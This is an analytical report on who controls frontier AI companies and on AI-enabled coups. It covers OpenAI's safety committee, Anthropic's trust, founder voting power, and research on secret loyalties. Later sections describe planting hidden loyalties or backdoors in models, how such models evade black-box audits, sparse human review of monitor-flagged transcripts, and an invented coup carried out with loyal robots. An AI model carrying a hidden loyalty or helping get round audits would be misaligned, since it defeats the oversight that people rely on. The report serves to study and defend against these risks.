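The foundation's directors are free to give up the Class N shares. They must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in the shares' rights. He cannot veto either, but the notice gives him time to prepare a lawsuit. OpenAI and California can also end the memorandum by written agreement. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the deal.

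The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and the foundation's board is almost identical to the company's. In September 2026 Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to an audit by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had fought the restructuring. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October but had not yet named one. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

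OpenAI must also have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who is independent. Altman is the only director who works there, so the company easily meets the requirement if independence just means not being an employee. It might not meet it if business ties also counted against independence.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty of directors at a public benefit corporation. A director who allowed the release of an unsafe model because a delay would reduce revenue would be breaching the charter, whereas a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could call that decision a reasonable balance.

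The rule also reduces the legal problem of overlapping boards, since a director has the same duty on safety in both roles. In practice, though, the foundation's directors would still be reviewing their own decisions, probably from the same briefings.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue. But Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier assessment that the definition includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does, so the committee may be able to bring a doubtful case under the strict duty by taking it up.

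The committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets every threshold in OpenAI's own rules. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information its directors regularly get.

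Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, found it unusual for a minority shareholder to have this much oversight and said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, however, called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

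Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 partly answers Weissman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee's requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a launch. But Kolter didn't say which models it delayed or for how long, and requests that executives accept do little to test the committee's power. The committee is not known to have stopped a release that Altman wanted.

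The committee's bigger weakness may be that it has too few people to find problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

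The foundation could fix much of this itself. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Kolter's committee could ask for a dozen investigators with access to OpenAI's logs. If it has none, the directors most likely haven't asked for them or don't think they need them.

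### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded, and sought to undo OpenAI's shift towards a for-profit structure. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the OpenAI charity, but its directors rejected it. The charity had no shareholders, so Musk could not take the offer to them instead, as a bidder for an ordinary company could have.

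In March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, and the company went ahead with it that October. The trial in spring 2026 did not reverse it. That September the foundation still held its Class N shares, and the company's charter was unchanged.

Musk's lawsuit has mattered more for the evidence it produced than for any change in who controls OpenAI. Without it, Kolter's two delays would probably still be secret. But a lawsuit from a competitor is a poor way to supervise a charity. Musk runs a rival AI company that would gain if OpenAI did badly, and another donor with the same complaint might not have been able to pay for years of litigation. The attorneys general are better placed to enforce the charity's purpose because they don't need to show that they lost anything, and California's attorney general can take a dispute over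 the memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It described the trust as an independent body of five people without a financial stake, who would choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Under the 2023 terms, trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, currently chairs the trust.

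Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes this arrangement and a new one for the founders. The company filed it on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. By then the trust's single Class T share elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That majority may be less secure than it sounds, because thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes one of these seats as "trickier" than the rest.

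The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trust would have to elect directors willing to do so and remove any who weren't. The trustees also have no vote on most other shareholder matters.

Seven founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, control most of those votes through Founder LLC. It holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The seven decide by majority, so four of them can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

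Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But parts of it are familiar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares it with the New York Times, where one family has long used its shares to elect about 70% of the directors.

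Critics of Anthropic's trust have mostly worried about how shareholders could get rid of it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

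The public offering reduced the danger from outside investors. Amazon and Google, the largest of them, receive Class N shares, which ordinarily have no votes, and the public can't outvote the founders. But thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. If he is right, the executives the trust is supposed to supervise and their staff are now the people best able to weaken it.

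The trust is still of some use, because the founders would need a good deal of support from employees, who chose to work at a company that advertises its caution and might refuse. An open attempt to remove the trustees would also be embarrassing. The trust is probably safer when a quarrel divides the founders or the staff than when they agree with one another and only the trustees object.

The founders' special share will lapse once most of them have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will then split its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need more than one election to replace the directors. The trust would be the strongest single force on the board. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's own share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

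Anthropic's directors have a looser duty on safety than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's public purpose. They could lawfully reject a safety measure as too expensive, which OpenAI's charter appears to forbid. Anthropic has a separate safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

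Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. That status exempts Anthropic from some rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee, where she helps vet candidates for the board that supervises her and her brother.

### How a minority of shares can carry most of the votes

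Many technology companies give their founder a class of shares with ten votes each. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 ten-vote shares, and the public owns 900 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 votes and the public has 900, so she holds about 53% of the votes with 10% of the shares.

If a founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares, and each of hers has *k* votes while all others have one, she has a majority when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, she needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%.

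This kind of control shrinks when the founder sells shares. If she sells 20 of her shares and they become ordinary shares, as they usually do, she has 800 votes against 920 and loses her majority. Issuing many new ordinary shares would have a similar effect.

Anthropic's Class F share does not shrink in this way. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's ordinary holding at between 241 million and 245 million shares, or about 1.7 billion in total. A $1.1 trillion valuation at the offer price of $83 implies about 13.3 billion shares, so the seven founders own roughly 13% of Anthropic, and any four of them about 7%. Those four could sell or donate most of their holdings and still direct 50.1% of the general vote.

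The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Under the usual ten-vote arrangement, giving away that much could end their control. The Class F share lets them keep control, so they could one day run the company with very little of their own money at risk.

### A parent company and two powerful founders

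After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought one corporation should not control a technology as powerful as AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

DeepMind had very little to bargain with. Google owned its shares, paid for its computers and had covered its losses for years. The founders could have resigned, perhaps with many of their researchers, but they would have left their models and compute behind. A company has its best chance of getting protections like these before it sells itself, when it can still refuse the deal.

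Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, no longer run its parent company, Alphabet, but they still control it. Together they hold a small majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they agreed, they could replace the board that appoints the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who oversees Google DeepMind.

Mark Zuckerberg has even more power at Meta because he is also its chief executive and chairman. He owns roughly 13% of the shares and has about 60% of the votes. Meta's directors can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then vote to replace them. For years shareholders raised child safety policies at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety.

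Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC later reported that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. No foundation, trust or attorney general had a right to be consulted about xAI's change. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June in an offering that concentrated power in his hands.

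### If the chief executive removes the head of safety

Suppose a month before a large launch, a chief executive decides to remove his head of safety because he finds her obstructive. The people who oversee him think she has been right. In the United States, she would have little protection of her own, because employers can usually dismiss a senior manager without giving a reason. In London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, she could claim unfair dismissal, but she would be more likely to win compensation than to get her job back.

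The table applies each company's published arrangements to this case, and ordinary company law where they are silent.

| Company | Who could object | What they could lawfully do | What they would know | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee and the foundation's board | Halt the launch, claim a right to approve the dismissal, or replace the company's directors | What the company's directors hear, and whatever Kolter asks for | Revenue, some of the value of the foundation's own stake, and perhaps another staff revolt |
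| Anthropic | The trustees and the directors they elect | Replace those directors, who could overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Board papers for directors; mostly what others tell them for trustees | A fight with the founders, who might try to change the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai and Alphabet's directors | Overrule or replace the laboratory's chief executive | Probably little about one manager in one division | A damaged relationship with the head of the laboratory |
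| Meta | Independent directors | Vote against Zuckerberg | Board papers | Their seats |
| xAI | SpaceX's directors | Vote against Musk | Board papers | Probably their seats |

OpenAI's committee has the most useful power here because it can hold the launch without winning the argument over the dismissal. It could block the model's release until someone it trusts has reviewed the evidence. That would be far less disruptive than removing Altman, and the committee could reverse it within days. It would also remove one motive for the dismissal, since the chief executive could no longer speed up the launch by getting rid of the person delaying it.

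Whether the committee could block the dismissal itself depends on its contract with the company, which OpenAI has not published. The committee could argue that removing the head of safety during a review is plainly an action "relating to safety and security". The company could reply that this phrase covers only models and tests, and that management decides whom to hire and fire.

The committee might also hear too late. At OpenAI the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, doesn't report directly to Altman, so she could be removed without the matter going to the board. Kolter's right to see what directors see is of little use if nobody tells the directors. He would then depend on a call from Jain or from a colleague brave enough to make one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs.

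Anthropic's trustees have a slower and blunter power. They would need to persuade four directors, or replace those who refused, and then hope the four voted together against the three the founders chose. This might take weeks, and the launch could be over by then. The trustees would also be weighing one manager's job against the stability of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A board that can respond only by changing its own membership or dismissing the chief executive will probably not intervene in most cases.

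Anthropic's founders could act more quickly. If Dario Amodei wanted to remove someone and four of the other six objected, they could threaten to replace the three directors the founders elect. If the trust sided with them, they would control the whole board. The Straits Times rightly contrasts this shared power with Musk's power at SpaceX. But the seven founders have worked together since before Anthropic existed, so they may be slow to vote against one another.

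The case is more awkward if the head of safety is also a founder, like Jared Kaplan, who has served as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. Financial Express reports that each "continuing" founder has one vote in Founder LLC. If a founder who loses his job also loses his vote, dismissing him would remove a critic from the group best able to reverse the dismissal.

Alphabet could side with a head of safety more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could, because it has other large sources of income and a delay to one model wouldn't threaten its survival. But nobody outside Alphabet's management has a special right to intervene on behalf of safety at Google DeepMind, so the decision would depend on whether Pichai agreed with the head of safety. At Meta and xAI, independent directors could publicly resign in protest. This could embarrass the founder, but he would then choose, or at least approve,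 their successors.

### Can a strong founder protect safety from investors?

People who defend founder control argue that a safety decision may cost a lot of money now and bring no benefit that shareholders can see. If a company holds back a model and no disaster happens, investors may conclude that the delay was unnecessary. A fund that plans to sell its shares next year has little reason to pay for a precaution that might matter in ten years. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore such investors, block a takeover and keep a cautious chief executive after a bad quarter.

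Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it might delay or abandon opportunities even when this lowers the value of their shares. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. To keep that promise, Amodei needs the support of three other founders and a trust that doesn't turn against him, whereas an ordinary chief executive would need patient shareholders.

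OpenAI's directors quickly backed down in 2023, which gives the argument some support. A founder whom employees want to work for could probably have forced through an equally expensive decision, because the staff would have been less likely to leave.

But the same votes protect a reckless founder. Meta's shareholders wanted more attention to children's safety, but Zuckerberg could ignore them because he held a majority of the votes. Investors can have good reasons to want caution, since lawsuits, new regulation or a public disaster may cost them far more than a late product. Founder control removes their influence whether they push for caution or for speed. The company then depends on the judgement of a founder whom nobody can vote out, and that judgement may change with age, rivalry or wealth.

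Founders want things besides safety. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors. This doesn't quite contradict Amodei's promise, because a company can take all the time it needs to check each model and still build the next one as fast as its checks allow. But the founders had the votes to choose a slower plan, so shareholders did not force this one on them.

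Anthropic's commitments to suppliers may limit its ability to delay launches more than its shareholders do. By the time of the listing, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised tens of billions more in November. The founders could halt a launch for several months and the company could still pay its bills. A pause of several years would be much harder, because most of the remaining $825 billion has to come from models that Anthropic has not yet sold, and a voting majority does not let the founders postpone those payments.

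## How insiders could use powerful models to seize power

A founder with a majority of the votes still needs employees to carry out her decisions. In 2023 that dependence allowed OpenAI's staff to undo a valid board vote. Heads of state depend on soldiers and officials in much the same way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research centre, argues that advanced AI could let both kinds of leader act without other people's cooperation.

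The argument applies only to AI systems that outperform the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots. The three authors accept that the AI of April 2025 was far less capable than this. They wrote the report then because they expected safeguards to take time to build, and because many researchers and executives thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

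### Why coups have needed so many people

The first premise is that nobody seizes a country alone. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the plotters needed at least some soldiers to obey them and the rest not to intervene. Davidson explains how plotters get this cooperation in an interview on episode *46* of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They might take over a radio station, or gather the commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup and wait to see if anyone objects.

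A small part of an army can win this way if the rest stays passive. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to refuse. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unwilling to cooperate.

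The second premise is that AI could do these people's work. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, each working day and night. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain uses for the same work, which is far from certain. With good enough robots, the copies could replace soldiers as well as civil servants and engineers.

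If both premises are true, a leader who controls the AI no longer has to persuade anyone. Davidson told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need healthy, empowered citizens to stay competitive. Its rulers would have less reason to look after them.

The argument doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions. A plotter who wrongly believed his AI was obedient could still take power with its help, although he might later lose that power to the AI.

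### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

The report describes three ways for a small group to get this kind of control. In the first, AI systems are openly loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state could argue that military robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. In the company example, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers overrule them, saying these would reduce productivity. If an executive later tells the system to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, it will probably comply, because no law clearly forbids this.

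The second way is to give a model a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines this as intentionally causing a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. Unplanned faults therefore don't count. The simplest secret loyalties resemble ordinary backdoors, in which a particular signal makes a model take a particular action. A model with the most advanced kind would judge for itself when and how to help that person or group.

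In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider backdoors already feasible. They think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf but may gain these abilities soon. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a chief executive could have them pass a hidden loyalty from each generation to the next. An army might eventually buy a system that had acquired its loyalty years before the army asked for any tests.

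The third way is exclusive access to the strongest models. Employees of AI companies use new models months before the public does, and some use versions with few safety restrictions. The report predicts that companies will limit this access as models become more dangerous. There are good reasons for such limits, and OpenAI tightened access to its model weights after the Hugging Face attack. But a chief executive can usually exempt himself from them, and can also direct more compute to his own projects. The security measures that safety staff ask for could therefore leave a few executives with abilities that nobody else in the company can match or examine.

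The report combines all three in a short story. In 2030 the US government merges the country's most advanced AI work into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he orders the systems to make every later model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's technology is so far ahead of theirs, and the military deploys drones and tanks built on these models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

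The story puts its events in a plausible order, but it needs several unlikely ones to happen together, and it isn't evidence that a coup is likely. Reeves gets rid of his own staff years before he controls any military force, and at that stage an outsider would see only a well-run research project cutting its costs.

### When staff can no longer stop a project

Threatening to leave gives employees leverage only if their employer would struggle without them, and AI could weaken that leverage. Suppose a project involves 1,000 units of work a month, each employee does one unit, and the project stops if fewer than 800 units get done. If AI does a share *a* of the work, 1,000 × (1 − *a*) employees do the rest. The project's leader needs 800 − 1,000*a* of them to stay, a number that falls to zero when *a* reaches 80%.

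| Share of work done by AI | Employees | Employees the leader must keep | Share of employees who must refuse to stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 800 | Just over 20% |
| 25% | 750 | 550 | About 27% |
| 50% | 500 | 300 | Just over 40% |
| 75% | 250 | 50 | Just over 80% |
| 80% or more | 200 or fewer | 0 | Even a walkout by everyone would fail |

Employees lose much of their leverage well before AI can do all their work. If AI did half of it, a walkout would need twice as large a share of employees to cause the same disruption. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in 2023, but few protests get that much support.

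Some employees have more power to stop a project than others. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 each control a step that nobody else may carry out, such as approving a large training run or releasing the weights to another team. Any one of the ten can stop the project by refusing, however much of the other work AI does. If AI takes over eight of those steps, only two people can still do this. The share of work done by AI would hardly change, so a company could report modest automation while removing most of the people who could stop the project on their own.

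The people who control the last few steps still done by humans might have more leverage for a while, because the rest of the work has to wait for them. But that also gives the company a stronger reason to replace them. If a job takes ten days and AI cuts nine of them to almost nothing, the last human step takes nearly all the remaining time. Automating that step then makes the job many times faster, whereas automating it first would have saved only one day in ten. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

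Powerful models might make internal disagreements much easier for executives to win, even if those executives never considered taking over a country. A company that could manage without its safety researchers would have less reason to give them compute, put up with their open letters or persuade them to stay.

### How much of the work AI already does

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, have collected AI companies' own figures on the handover of AI research to AI agents. Their paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), divides this handover into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

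Companies have automated most of the first part. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code the company merged into its software. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

Anthropic's most widely quoted figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. On the scale used, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" is one step below full autonomy and still involves human supervision. Anthropic has noted that its own models rated the work. Overly generous ratings would inflate the figure, and nobody outside the company has published a check. The increase over six months may be more reliable than the 26% figure itself, provided the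 rating method stayed the same.

Pistillo and colleagues claim more in their summary than their evidence supports. They say there that the figure means important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment, are increasingly passing to AI agents. But later in the paper they call decision-making the least advanced of the three parts and say that people still make the consequential decisions on whether to go ahead. There are early signs of change, such as an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction.

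Neither 90% nor 26% is the right number for the invented example, which depends on how much work would continue if people walked out. No company has published that figure. An engineer who supervises twenty agents may write almost no code, but the agents could still be useless without her. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, which suggests that Anthropic's staff could still stop most projects.

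People now read very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. That might be enough for routine coding if the monitors flag the right transcripts. It is less reassuring if the danger is an executive misusing an internal model, since the executive may have authority over the people who configure the monitors.

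Senior executives, the kind of insiders who worry Forethought, make many of the decisions still left to humans. If automation continues to replace junior employees first, it will remove people who might object and leave the final decisions with their bosses. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Companies that sell AI have reasons to sound confident about such dates, but they also decide how fast to automate.

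### What auditors can find

Someone who suspects a secret loyalty can order an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested this in a contest where one side trained models with hidden objectives and the other tried to discover them with differing amounts of access. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that methods for examining a model's internal workings could recover hidden objectives in that exercise, but that asking the model did not work under realistic conditions.

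Lamerton and Roger then tested something closer to a secret loyalty. They prepared small models that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. Their audits were "black-box", meaning auditors could give a model text and read its output but not look inside it. The researchers varied how much the auditors already knew.

| What the auditors knew | What they found |
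|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | Nothing |
| Models can have secret loyalties | Nothing |
| The circumstances in which the loyalty appears, but not whom it favours | Nothing |
| Whom it favours, but not the circumstances | Signs of the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts with any one method |
| Both | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of automated audits, but similar behaviour from some ordinary models |

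The result in the last row is less encouraging than it looks, because one ordinary model with no hidden loyalty also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An auditor with that much information can get a model to say almost anything, which makes it hard to tell a planted loyalty from a reply that just follows the auditor's prompting. Auditors also rarely know whom to suspect. They could start with a company's chief executive, but a hidden loyalty might favour an official or another employee.

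Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data picked out the harmful examples, though less precisely when they were a small part of the total. When auditors look for secret loyalties, what a company lets them see may therefore matter more than how clever their questions are. OpenAI let METR read extensive logs after the Hugging Face attack, but those logs would not have let METR inspect a model's training data. Auditors would also need some assurance that the data they received was complete.

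These experiments can't show how an audit of a frontier model would go. The largest model Lamerton and Roger tested had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its loyalty was narrow. A more capable model might conceal more, but its auditors would have better tools. The experiments also didn't test methods that examine a model's internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of defence: securing the systems that build a model, checking its data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped and doubt that commercial incentives alone will get the missing work funded.

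Davidson suggests making a secret loyalty riskier for whoever plants it. Companies could deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place outside their control. Even if today's auditors found nothing, better tests might expose the loyalty five years later, and an executive would have to consider that before planting it. Outsiders would need to confirm that the deposited model was the one the company used, which they could do by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that are calculated from the weights and change if the weights are altered.

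He also thinks the ideal group of plotters would include both the staff who shape a model's behaviour and the staff who test it. Companies can make this harder by keeping the two groups' systems separate. OpenAI appears to have had both groups under the same research leaders since July 2026, which makes technical barriers between the teams more important, though it doesn't in itself give anyone improper access.

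### Reasons to doubt that it would work

Unlike governments, AI companies do not have armies. Arms manufacturers have built fighter planes for decades without attempting a coup. Davidson says this is because soldiers operate the weapons and several companies supply them, so one company could not act alone. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer needed soldiers and one developer's models designed most weapons.

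But Davidson sees serious technical difficulties for a company leader. Modern armed forces would use hundreds of different AI systems rather than thousands of copies of one robot. A plotter would need some control over enough of them while military engineers, who already look for foreign sabotage, checked the designs. Davidson told AXRP that this "might just turn out not to be doable". It would be easier for a head of state, who could openly demand that military AI obey him and claim that the law supported him.

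Researchers who study today's authoritarian governments are sceptical for other reasons. Jie (Jason) Lian in the Journal of Democracy (2026) argues that AI helps rulers watch people but not control them, because rulers still rely on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a system for predicting who is disloyal needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the government punishes many harmless people and provokes a backlash, and if it is high, real opponents escape. Both arguments apply well to current technology. Forethought considers a world in which robots have replaced the enforcers, so Lian's point is mostly a reason to think the danger is further away. The threshold problem would remain in that world, though a ruler with an obedient robot army might care less about a backlash.

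Competition between AI companies is probably the best protection at present. Davidson thinks even two independent developers would reduce the risk considerably. Each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's AI could control a robot while the other's could switch it off. According to the report, competition may not last because training costs keep rising, the first company to automate its research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. No company appeared to have that kind of lead in late 2026. The shared technical limits Pachocki proposed that November might help prevent one if developers kept to them.

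Slow progress would also help, because legislators and directors would have time to notice the danger and respond. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. But slow progress would not protect employees' leverage, which in the invented example shrinks with every task that AI takes over. A gradual loss may be harder to resist than a sudden one, since no single step would justify a walkout.

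Leaks are another obstacle. Davidson says a planned coup would backfire if the company told its employees to keep quiet about it. The report responds that executives may one day be able to use AI for the secret work without telling any employees. For now, they would have to tell quite a few. Davidson urges staff to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to look for evidence that nobody can plant a secret loyalty in a model instead of assuming that nobody would. He opposes employees secretly altering a model to protect it, because that is too similar to what they fear. OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 are relevant because employees who are afraid to talk to outside evaluators about ordinary safety problems may also stay silent about something worse.

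Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that a company able to train a model to deceive everyone else should worry that the model is deceiving the company too. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders do. He also expects people to be able to plant secret loyalties before models can scheme successfully on their own. But he conceded that an executive with this worry would hesitate to deploy the model throughout an army. The Hugging Face attack and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra give Filan's argument some support. It would be foolish to stage a coup with systems that go beyond their instructions, although an overconfident leader might try.

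Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the same figure for the next 30 years. He explained that, roughly, somebody would have to decide to do something outrageous and the plan would have to work, and he gave each step a chance of about 40%. Multiplying the two gives 16%, and he wondered whether the total should be higher, since both a company's leaders and a head of state could try. Davidson is one of the people who have studied the question most closely, and he considers a coup unlikely but far from negligible. However, there are no past cases to test his estimate against, and a reader who put each step at 10% would get a total of 1%.

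### Remedies and their costs

The report proposes rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways of spreading power among more people. The table lists the main remedies. Many of the drawbacks come from the report, but those of longer audits, several suppliers and slower decisions were added here.

| Remedy | What it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to obey the law and refuse to help plant hidden loyalties | An obedient AI workforce helping with a coup | Models may refuse legitimate research, and the law is sometimes unclear |
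| Auditing models, training data and code | A secret loyalty passing unnoticed into later models | Auditors see trade secrets, and releases may take longer |
| Security rules that bind executives, such as approval by several people | One insider altering a model or using an unrestricted version | Slower research and some legal risk |
| Disclosing what models can do and who uses how much compute | Secret projects | Rivals or hostile states may learn from the disclosures |
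| Sharing strong models with staff, auditors and public bodies | Exclusive access | More people could misuse or leak them |
| Buying military AI from several independent developers | One company's hidden loyalty reaching every weapon | Higher prices, and systems that are harder to connect |
| Keeping employees and independent boards involved in decisions | The disappearance of people who can refuse | Slower decisions than a fully automated rival makes |

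A rule that AI must obey the law is hard to apply when laws conflict, or in a constitutional crisis, which is usually a dispute over what the law is. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal act, and that an army of strictly law-abiding robots would have ended the American Revolution early. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem and said he had underestimated it. Governments that automate their armies will in effect decide in advance which side the robots take in a future crisis, perhaps without discussing it. Davidson suggested that AI could predict how reasonable judges acting in good faith would rule, but people may disagree about who is reasonable.

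The report also proposes that a company's AI should not help executives weaken oversight by directors or shareholders. Such a rule could matter long before any coup, but it would be difficult to apply. Executives are allowed to seek a director's removal, as Altman did with Toner in 2023, and sometimes a director should go. If a chief executive asked a model to draft the case against a director, it would be hard for the model to distinguish ordinary board politics from an attempt to escape oversight. The company could let the model help but keep a record that the board can read. Executives would dislike that, and might use another company's model.

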